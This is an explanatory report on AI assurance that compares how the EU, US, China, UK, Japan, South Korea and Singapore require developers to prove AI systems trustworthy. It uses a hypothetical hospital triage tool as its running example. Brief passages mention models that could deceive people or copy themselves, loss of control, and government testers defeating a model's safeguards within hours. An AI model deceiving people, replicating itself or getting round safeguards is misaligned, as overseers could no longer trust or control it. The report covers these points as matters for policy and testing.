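# Why countries struggle to agree on AI assurance, and what competition does to it

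## What AI assurance is and what countries would have to agree on

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. It traces the term to accountancy, where an outside firm checks a company's books so that investors do not have to take the company's word. With AI, the work ranges from a developer's own tests before release to an outside auditor's interviews with engineers. It is always done for somebody who needs evidence to decide whether to rely on the system.

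The developers of an AI system and the people who rely on it are often in different countries. For example, one company trains a model, a company elsewhere builds a product on it, and a hospital on another continent buys the product. If these countries ask for different evidence, or distrust one another's inspectors, the seller has to repeat the assurance work for each market. Governments have found it hard to agree on what the evidence must show, partly because "agreeing on assurance" can mean at least six different things.

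Even specialists define "assurance" differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) separates it from auditing. In that paper, an audit looks mainly at a system's outcomes, usually after release, to find failures, while assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for something much closer to this idea of assurance, since its audits cover a company's internal practices and continue over time. The US defence vocabulary in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) uses "assurance" for a state and a different term for the activity. Under its definition, a system has assurance when there are "grounds for sufficient confidence" that it will do its job without unacceptable risk. A contract that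 requires "assurance" without defining it could therefore oblige a supplier either to carry out a procedure or to achieve a result.

All of these definitions depend on a distinction between trust, which is whether people rely on a system, and trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that reliance. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a UK government advisory body, describes what happens when the two don't match. People who trust an untrustworthy system expose themselves to harm, and people who distrust a trustworthy one lose its benefits. Justified trust requires both trust and trustworthiness, so assurance has to solve an information problem (finding out whether the system deserves trust) and a communication problem (getting the answer to people in a form they can use). An advertising campaign can raise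 trust without changing the system, while a rigorous test report can't help the public decide whether to trust a system if nobody outside the company reads it.

### How assurance differs from regulation and from safety research

Regulation tells developers what they must do, and assurance produces information about whether they have done it. A government can regulate with very little assurance, for instance by punishing developers after an accident and asking for nothing beforehand. National laws differ a good deal in how much assurance they require, but demand for it also comes from elsewhere. The British trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now ask for assurance evidence before they invest, and that insurers consider it when deciding on coverage.

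Safety research studies how AI systems fail and how to make them fail less. Assurance applies the methods of that research to a particular system in a particular use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that testing alone is insufficient for assurance. Suppose a model answers medical exam questions very well. To conclude from that score that a particular hospital can safely use the model at night, somebody has to argue that the exam resembles the work, explain what happens when the model makes a mistake, and look for facts that would defeat the argument.

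### From criteria to a decision

Older industries have a settled procedure and vocabulary for assurance. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines its subject as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The requirements, or assurance criteria, have to exist before the assessment begins. A test method then specifies how to collect the evidence. An assessor applies the method, reviews the results, decides whether the system meets the criteria and issues a statement. If the assessor is independent, that statement is a certificate. An accreditation body confirms that the assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. A buyer or regulator then reads the certificate and decides what to do. The certificate does not force that decision,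 and ISO/IEC note that it carries no legal guarantee by itself.

If any link is missing, the others lose much of their value. The UK government argues for criteria on the grounds that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The case for accreditation is that a buyer who cannot judge an AI system usually cannot judge an AI auditor either. For that reason, Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* asks policymakers for ways to establish justified trust in assurers. The chain is already forming around ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for firms that certify companies against it. Such a certificate covers the organisation's management but does not establish how well any single model behaves.

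ISO and IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. A first-party assessment comes from the provider, and it remains first-party if the provider hires and controls a consultant to do it. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser. A third-party assessment comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. ISO and IEC count regulators who enforce product law as second parties, reasoning that they represent users. AI researchers use "third party" more loosely. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, could include a colleague from another department. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by British and American government institutes as a success of third-party assessment, although ISO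 and IEC might well call it second-party.

The labels matter because each position has its own weakness. Developers know the most about their systems but also have the strongest reasons to present them favorably. Outsiders have fewer reasons to do so but, as Brundage and colleagues point out, often lack the access they need to judge the risks.

### Six things countries could agree on

Two governments that want to "agree on assurance" could be aiming at any of the following:

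1. Vocabulary: what words such as "safety", "bias" and "audit" mean.
2. Principles: which broad qualities an AI system ought to have.
3. Criteria: the stated requirements that turn those qualities into something an assessor can check.
4. Test methods and thresholds: how to measure, and what result counts as a pass.
5. Competence of assessors: who is fit to do the measuring.
6. Acceptance of results: whether one country will act on an assessment that someone carried out in the other.

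A hypothetical example shows how much these differ. Suppose a firm sells hospitals a triage tool that reads a nurse's notes on each arriving patient and ranks the patients by urgency. The tool runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which the firm did not train but pays another company to use. Hospitals in Country A and Country B both want the tool.

Countries would first have to agree on vocabulary, and translation alone can make that difficult. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety (the system should not harm people) and security (attackers should not be able to harm the system). In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) describes a self-driving car whose developer has addressed every identified hazard. An attacker then gets past the signature check on a software update and changes how the car perceives the road. Zhao argues that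 reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may examine the list of hazards and never ask for a threat model. An attacker could tamper with the triage tool in the same way, so that it gives patients with chest pain lower priority. Zhao also finds no settled Chinese translation of "AI assurance" in the national standard for AI terms. In *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, most of the practitioners Dias interviewed from Asia, Africa and Latin America noted that people in developing countries seldom use the term.

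Shared definitions would not give the two countries shared principles. They could define "explainable" identically and still disagree about whether a triage tool has to be explainable. They could both declare that medical AI must be safe and fair, but such declarations are fairly easy to sign because they leave the criteria open. Country A might ask for equal error rates across sexes and ethnic groups, and Country B across castes and languages. Dias gives a real case from India, where caste is a common ground of discrimination but is not covered by a well-known benchmark for bias in language models. Local evaluators had to check the benchmark's question templates by hand, have people verify that they suited Indian conditions, translate them into seven languages and devise new metrics before they could run any experiments.

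Even if both countries agree that the tool must rarely send an urgent patient to the waiting room, they may set different limits. Suppose an assessor runs it on the records of 1,000 urgent patients and it misses 30, or 3 per cent. If Country A tolerates 5 per cent and Country B only 2, the tool passes in Country A and fails in Country B on the same evidence. The countries could still disagree under a common limit of 4 per cent, because with 1,000 cases the 95 per cent confidence interval around the measured rate runs from about 2 per cent to slightly above 4. A regulator who compares the limit with the measured rate would approve the tool, while one who wants the whole interval below the limit would reject it.

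The average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients speak a minority language, and the tool misses 9 of them and 21 of the other 900. The overall miss rate is still 3 per cent, but it is 9 per cent for the minority and 2.3 per cent for everyone else. A country whose method does not split the results by language will not detect this difference.

Better measurement could resolve some of these disputes, but not all. How many records to test is a technical question, but whether a miss rate of 2 or 5 per cent is tolerable depends partly on what the tool replaces. A country with very few emergency doctors might sensibly accept a rate that a richer country would refuse. Dias reports that tolerance for AI risk varies between countries, and no test method can determine which tolerance a country should adopt.

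Even if the two countries also agree on one method and one limit, they need competent people to run the test, and what counts as competence in testing AI is not fully settled. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government reported that certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation. It judged the market too immature for accrediting assurance firms, and warned that certifying their processes could imply "consensus where it does not exist". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that do not know whom to hire to check their compliance.

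The triage tool is harder to audit if it is built on a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. Even an excellent medical laboratory in Country A may have no way to look inside the model, and the model's developer may be in another country and choose which auditors get access.

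Acceptance is a further step. Country B may think highly of Country A's laboratory and still insist on repeating the test at home, since its own regulator will have to answer for it if a patient dies. An older ISO/IEC guide distinguishes recognition arrangements, in which participants acknowledge that the others' results come from competent and equivalent procedures, from acceptance arrangements, in which they use those results. The International Accreditation Forum operates a worldwide recognition arrangement among accreditation bodies. IAF (2024) describes its purpose as ensuring that results from accredited assessors "can be accepted globally", though a government remains free to refuse them.

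However, countries do not always have to agree on the six levels in order. *Recommendation G* (2016), a set of trade recommendations to governments, treats the acceptance of assessment results as a separate issue, which governments can include in agreements on harmonising technical rules or pursue on its own. For example, Country B could accept the laboratory's finding of a 3 per cent miss rate but apply its own 2 per cent limit. The tool would fail there without having to be tested again.

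### What a "race to assurance" would be

A race to assurance is a competition in which firms or countries gain by offering more credible assurance than their rivals. This is not an established term. If hospitals in Country B paid more for triage tools whose miss rates an independent laboratory had confirmed, sellers would have a reason to seek that confirmation, and then to offer stronger evidence than their rivals.

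*Assuring Intelligence*, Nguyen's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, comes close to this idea. Nguyen expects AI markets to divide. Independently validated systems would sell for higher prices in health care, finance and government, while Chinese systems would sell mainly where price matters most, because foreign buyers do not find Chinese state certification credible. The argument is better read as a forecast, because it rests largely on historical parallels such as American aviation safety and gives no figures on what AI buyers now pay for validation.

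Nguyen also treats the race to establish trusted frameworks and the race to set global standards as one, predicting that the country which wins the first will win the second. But a country can win the second with undemanding standards. If Country A's 5 per cent limit became the international norm, its firms would avoid the cost of redesigning their products, and no hospital would have better evidence than before.

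Hurried assurance done for show could also be mistaken for a race to assurance. The CDEI uses the term "ethics washing" for companies commissioning assurance mainly for their reputation. The triage firm could test its tool on easy daytime cases, publish the result within a week and advertise the tool as independently assessed. More assurance activity is therefore weak evidence of a race to assurance. It matters more whether a bad system would have failed the assessment, and whether buyers can tell. Buyers may often be unable to tell. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves cause harm.

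Game theorists use "assurance" differently, to mean a player's confidence about what the other players will do. In an assurance game, every player prefers to cooperate if the others do, but a player who doubts the others will choose the safer option of not cooperating. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) follows this tradition in proposing technical means of helping rival states cooperate. Unlike a hospital, which wants assurance about a machine, a government in an arms race wants assurance about another government. The assurance dilemma is the difficulty such a government has in convincing its rival that it is keeping an agreement and will continue to keep it.

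## What different governments ask AI developers to prove

A hospital that wants evidence about a triage tool will often get only what some law required the developer to produce. These laws differ in what a developer must show, to whom, whether before or after release, and who checks. In late 2026 the differences are so large that, for the same model, the EU can require a detailed safety argument, China a test on politically sensitive questions, and the US federal government nothing.

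### The European Union

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in 2026. Most of it is product-safety law, like the EU's rules for lifts and toys. A manufacturer shows that a product meets essential requirements, puts a CE mark on it and may then sell it throughout the EU. Authorities inspect products once they are on sale and can order companies to withdraw them. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's purpose is to support the single market and the uptake of AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU or whose systems produce output used there. It exempts systems that serve solely military or national security purposes.

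In the EU, what a developer must prove depends on the risk its system poses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses are legal but carry the heaviest duties. They include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it has managed the risks, used suitable data, kept records, made human oversight possible and achieved adequate accuracy and security. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already cover.

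Most providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU will assess their own systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a company that sells AI for hiring, education, credit or policing goes through "internal control", which involves no outside body. A company that sells biometric systems, such as face recognition, may do the same if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated. AI in a medical device or another product that the EU already regulates goes through the existing procedure for that product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, notes that among the listed high-risk uses, outside assessment still applies only to biometrics.

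The triage tool shows how these categories affect who assesses a product. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, which by itself would lead to self-assessment. But software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device, and EU device law normally requires a notified body, an outside assessor, to examine it. The triage tool would therefore probably need outside assessment. The same firm could sell the same hospital a tool for choosing which nurses to hire without any outside assessment.

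The self-assessment has three steps, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it developed the system as the documentation describes. In the outside procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, and continues to monitor the provider afterwards. It can also ask for the training data, and it runs its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. Under either procedure, a provider that substantially modifies its system has to repeat the assessment. Systems that keep learning after release can change in ways the provider specified at the start without a new assessment.

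This arrangement fits poorly with the Act's concern for fundamental rights. Providers assess their own systems in hiring, credit, education and policing, where AI is most likely to violate somebody's rights. Outside assessors mainly check biometrics and products for which the EU already had inspectors. The self-assessments have some force, since authorities can later demand the documentation and punish a provider whose claims were false. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it has to consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

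The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models because nobody can list in advance everything people will use them for. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three duties for every provider: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also notify the Commission, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* includes adversarial testing among their duties, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Systemic risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

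The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes what a provider of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can submit to show that it has met these duties. The main document is a Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. In it, the company must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, state its safety margins and name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. This is close to the kind of argument Bloomfield and Rushby consider necessary for assurance. The company also supplies all relevant evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge for itself what the scores mean. For its most capable models, it normally updates the report at least every six months.

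The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the company has acted in good faith and sends an interim version. The office doesn't have to approve the model before release. The code also requires independent external evaluators, but an encyclopedia article on it, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions. A company doesn't need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter a good deal because so few people can evaluate a frontier model.

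Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover and have a model withdrawn. It still calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice", and it may not have the staff to do much else. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Most large developers had signed the code, but Meta had not, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

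Which authority enforces the rules also depends on who built the system. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises general-purpose models and any systems their providers build on them, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The triage firm would therefore answer to a national authority, and the company whose model it uses would answer to the AI Office. If an assessor needed to know why the model behaves as it does, the two authorities would have to share information.

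### The United States

American federal law imposes no general duty to prove that an AI model is safe. Faveri and colleagues found in October 2025 that no federal law or regulation applied to systems such as language models, and Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. But older laws still cover particular uses. The Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software as a device, so the triage firm might well need its authorisation.

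The federal government offers guidance for everything else. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an organisation can govern, map, measure and manage the risks of its AI. Organisations decide whether to follow it and how much risk to tolerate, and they don't have to show anyone the results.

NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Developers have a reason to cooperate because the government has classified knowledge of these threats. But the voluntary agreements give CAISI no power to inspect a model without the developer's consent or to delay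 a release.

According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Hiroki Hibuka told a February 2026 panel that the United States relies on high-level principles beforehand and on litigation afterwards. The idea, in Hibuka's account, is that companies should be free to innovate and should pay if they cause harm.

An injured person needs evidence to win a lawsuit, though, and often has none. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, gave the example of hiring discrimination in Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026). American law prohibits it, but a rejected candidate can hardly prove that a hiring tool discriminated if nobody had to disclose how the tool works or assess its effects. So even a system that relies on liability after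 release seems to need some duty to produce evidence earlier.

Some US cities and states have passed laws against bias in AI tools. New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) looked at 391 employers in the city and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it, and outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rule. Colorado's SB 24-205 (2024) instead requires "reasonable care" to avoid discrimination, but by late 2025 a task force was already working on changes.

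California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, deals with catastrophic risks from frontier models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing these risks and, with each new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessment and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law does not require an audit, and no official reviews the report before release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025.

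The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore require a full risk assessment in the EU, while in California its developer would not have to publish a report on it. Both thresholds can miss very capable models, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of computing.

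Congress has discussed a good deal and passed little. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. By early December there were three major proposals on frontier AI, which the news outlet Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what a developer would have to do:

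- **FRONTIER Act.** The House version of July 2026, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Its sponsors wanted uniform national rules in place of a patchwork of state ones. Representative Lori Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards, which leaves open how safe a model would have to be.
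- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, roughly as a drug company does before selling a drug.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

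The MONITOR Act would break most sharply with current American practice, because developers would carry the burden of proof before anyone was harmed. The SAFE AI Act keeps the traditional reliance on liability and adds inspectors who could see the evidence while it still exists.

### China

China already requires proof before a chatbot opens to the public, and state officials check it. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* in 2023. The measures cover generative AI services for the public in mainland China, but not research or tools that a company uses only internally. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, its provider has to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities. A triage tool that only hospital staff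 use might fall outside these measures and need approval as a medical device instead.

*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, sets numerical requirements for the assessment. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. It draws at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample that it ought to answer. Without the last limit, a provider could pass with a model that refuses almost everything. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and it submits the results with its filing.

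These pass marks are more exact than anything in the EU's code or California's law, but they measure different things. Threats to state power, national security and "core socialist values" come first among the 31 risks. Discrimination, violations of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine come further down the list. The document also tells providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for these. A Chinese filing is therefore good evidence that a chatbot handles political topics as the state wishes, but weak evidence about the catastrophic risks that concern the EU and California.

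Officially, the provider only files its service, but the procedure works much like licensing. The *Financial Times* reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials were testing models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, many of them about political sensitivities and President Xi. Similarly, the national standard that China based on the committee's requirements in 2025 is formally only a recommendation, but a provider that ignored it would struggle to complete its filing. The labelling standard of the same year is legally mandatory and requires services to mark AI-generated content with both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata.

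On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Current rules focus on the launch of a service, so life-cycle standards could also cover development before launch and monitoring afterwards. The announcement does not specify what developers will have to show.

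### The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Singapore

These four governments think that people will use AI more if they have good reason to trust it, and that the economy will grow as a result. They disagree about how much law is needed to justify that trust.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and leaves AI regulation to existing regulators. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, argued at the panel with Givens that data-protection law already regulates AI and that a new AI law would be redundant. A company that processes personal data in risky ways must assess the impact beforehand, and the regulator can ask to see the assessment. Amanda Craig of Microsoft replied that companies' internal programmes need outside regulation to sustain trust.

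The British approach works best where an AI system falls within an existing regulator's remit. Data-protection law covers the triage tool because it reads patients' notes, and the medical devices regulator may have authority over it too. But a model that helps someone plan a cyberattack may not misuse personal data. The government relies on its AI Security Institute for dangers like this. The institute tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. At the panel with Hibuka, Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, said that in early 2025 the institute's testers needed only minutes to find a method that reliably got around a new model's safeguards, and a year later they needed seven to ten hours. These tests give the government evidence, but no British law obliges developers to submit to them.

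Japan passed an AI promotion act in 2025. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harms and issue guidance, but it contains no fines. Japan is less permissive than the act suggests. Hibuka pointed out that Japan has long preferred to set detailed rules in advance for each sector, so a company may face strict requirements from a medical or transport regulator even though the AI act itself imposes almost none.

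South Korea went further with its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks, provide for human oversight and keep records of what they did. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and submit the results to the science ministry. Companies need only "endeavour" to obtain outside certification of high-impact systems, but public bodies must give preference to certified products when they buy. The largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. For a large company, the prospect of government contracts is probably a stronger motive than the fines.

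Singapore legislates against harms that are already clear and leaves the rest to existing sector laws and flexible codes of practice. Denise Wong, a deputy commissioner at its data-protection authority, gave deepfakes in elections as an example of a clear harm. For general assurance, the government developed AI Verify, a free toolkit that combines technical tests with a checklist about how a company manages its AI. The company runs it on its own premises and decides who sees the report. AI Verify sets no pass mark and doesn't certify that a system is safe. A buyer can learn a lot from a shared report, but companies with poor results have little reason to share theirs, and the buyer may never find out that they ran the tests.

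### Governments that cannot check

All of these arrangements depend on somebody in the country being able to assess an AI system. Even EU member states were late in setting up the authorities and assessment arrangements the AI Act needs, according to the EU's 2026 amending regulation. Much of the world has far less capacity. Dias cites a study that places 75 per cent of the world's clusters of AI chips in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run advanced AI. Testers elsewhere have to rent computing power, and access to a closed model through its developer's interface can cost them thousands of dollars.

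Most AI testing takes place in English, which fewer than 20 per cent of people speak. India has 22 official languages, and Africa has an estimated 1,500 to 3,000 languages. A model's safeguards may work in English but fail in a language that nobody tested, and the country where people speak that language may have no laboratory to detect the failure. According to Dias, two of the countries affected, India and Brazil, are the largest users of ChatGPT after the United States.

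A government in this position could copy the AI Act word for word and still depend on the developer's account of its own product. It could also accept assessments from abroad, but those may have been designed around other countries' concerns. Dias reports that governments in Southeast Asia worry particularly about AI-assisted fraud, while Pacific island states are concerned about environmental damage and control over indigenous data. The Chinese question bank and California's report on catastrophic risk cover little of this. Dias suggests starting with checks on how companies manage their AI, which need less computing power than tests of models. This is a realistic first step, but it leaves the models untested.

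Some developing countries hesitate to impose requirements on foreign AI companies because they fear diplomatic retaliation. The EU is a large enough market to demand a Model Report from an American developer, but a small country that made the same demand might lose access to the product.

The table compares the main rules as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out sector laws, such as those for medical devices, and the pending American bills.

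| Jurisdiction | What the developer must show | To whom | Before or after release | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems (duties start in 2027 and 2028) | That the system meets requirements on risk, data, oversight, accuracy and security | Authorities on request; a notified body in some cases | Before, and again after a substantial modification | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometrics and many regulated products |
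| EU: models with systemic risk | Why the remaining risks are acceptable, with test results | AI Office | Around release, then with regular updates | The developer, outside evaluators with exemptions, and the AI Office |
| US: federal | Nothing in general | CAISI, if the developer agrees | Whenever the two sides agree | CAISI |
| US: California | A safety framework, a risk summary for each frontier model, and incident reports | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | Framework and summary by release; incidents after | No advance check; the attorney general can sue |
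| China: public generative AI | Pass marks on content and refusals; labels on AI output | Cyberspace Administration | Before launch; labels throughout | The provider or a hired assessor, then officials |
| United Kingdom | Compliance with existing law, such as data-protection assessments | The relevant regulator | Both, depending on the law | Existing regulators; the AI Security Institute by agreement |
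| Japan | Little under the AI law itself | Government, if it investigates | Mostly after | Government, without power to fine under that law |
| South Korea | Risk management for high-impact AI; risk assessments for the largest models | Science ministry | Throughout the system's life | The company and the ministry; certification is optional |
| Singapore | Compliance with rules on specific harms; other testing is voluntary | Regulators; anyone the company chooses for voluntary tests | Both | Regulators; the company itself for AI Verify |

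## Whether different regulatory philosophies rule out common criteria

Governments that ask developers for such different proof may seem unable to agree on any common criteria. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Countries value different things.
2. Assurance criteria express values.
3. Countries can agree on criteria only if they agree on the values behind them.
4. Therefore, common criteria are out of reach.

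The argument is about values, which are easy to confuse with regulatory philosophies. A regulatory philosophy is a government's general view of when it should intervene and who should carry the burden of proof. Governments with different philosophies can still use the same criterion, unless those philosophies rest on conflicting values. Suppose the criterion is that a triage tool may miss no more than 2 per cent of urgent patients. The EU could require proof of this before the tool goes on sale, an American court could use it to decide whether the seller was negligent, and a hospital in Singapore could write it into a purchase contract.

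### Testing the premises

Countries value different things, but they describe their values in very similar words. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) cites a 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues, which found that ethics guidelines were converging on five principles (transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy) but interpreting them differently. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, said on a panel that countries can agree on a term such as transparency without much difficulty, but find it much harder to turn the term into measures (South China Morning Post, *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens*, 2025).

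Some evidence is more optimistic, though it is weak. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding studied 714 documents from the United Nations, NATO, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy democracies). They sorted the documents by theme with ChatGPT's help and judged the four organisations' approaches complementary. But international organisations mostly publish what their members could accept, so their documents leave out many disagreements. NATO and the WTO may also seem compatible because one writes about defence and the other about trade.

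Differences in values are not enough to rule out common criteria, because values also differ within countries that have them. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination while the federal government imposed no general duty of that kind, yet the United States has common national criteria for drugs and aircraft.

The second premise, that criteria express values, is true of some criteria but barely true of others. Schiff (2026), in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, notes that bias can mean a gap between groups in false positive rates, or inequality that goes back to historical discrimination. Transparency can mean publishing an audit, explaining a model's decisions or merely telling people they are dealing with an AI. Schiff concludes that no single criterion for either is objectively correct.

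Arithmetic can force a choice between values even when everyone accepts the same data. Suppose the triage tool flags 90 per cent of urgent patients and 10 per cent of the others, among both old and young patients. Older patients are more often urgent.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Urgent patients | 200 | 100 |
| Urgent patients the tool flags | 180 | 90 |
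| Other patients the tool flags | 80 | 90 |
| Share of flagged patients who are urgent | 69% | 50% |

The tool passes if Country A defines fairness as equal error rates, but fails if Country B requires a flag to be equally reliable for both age groups. A flag is right 69 per cent of the time for older patients and only half the time for younger ones. As long as the tool raises some false alarms and the groups differ in how often they are urgent, it cannot satisfy both definitions. More testing will not settle the disagreement, because the two countries already agree on every number in the table.

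Other criteria reflect values that almost everyone shares. Any government, whatever its view of fairness, can use a rule that test reports must identify the exact version of the model.

The third premise is the weakest, because people can support the same rule for different reasons. Two governments may both want chatbots to refuse to help with biological weapons, one because it cares about its citizens' lives and the other because it fears for its own survival, and both can use the same test. The EU's code and China's security requirements both mention this danger, although the Chinese document sets no pass mark for it.

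Rivals can also gain from the same information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from several regions, compares AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. It lists risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some verification methods as areas where AI competitors could also collaborate. The aviation example shows that competitors can share safety criteria, although governments do not have to follow scientists' advice.

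Common criteria also do not require common laws. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, recommends that countries seek compatible safety evidence rather than identical legal systems. Its suggestions include common incident categories, event records that investigators in other countries can read, and safety notices that cross borders. If a delivery robot injured someone in Country A, Country B could use the accident record even if its courts would assign blame differently.

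### Five kinds of disagreement

The argument also assumes that countries disagree about criteria because they disagree about values. They may instead differ in how much risk they tolerate, what they count as evidence, what they stand to gain or whom they trust to do the assessment, and each of these differences has a different remedy.

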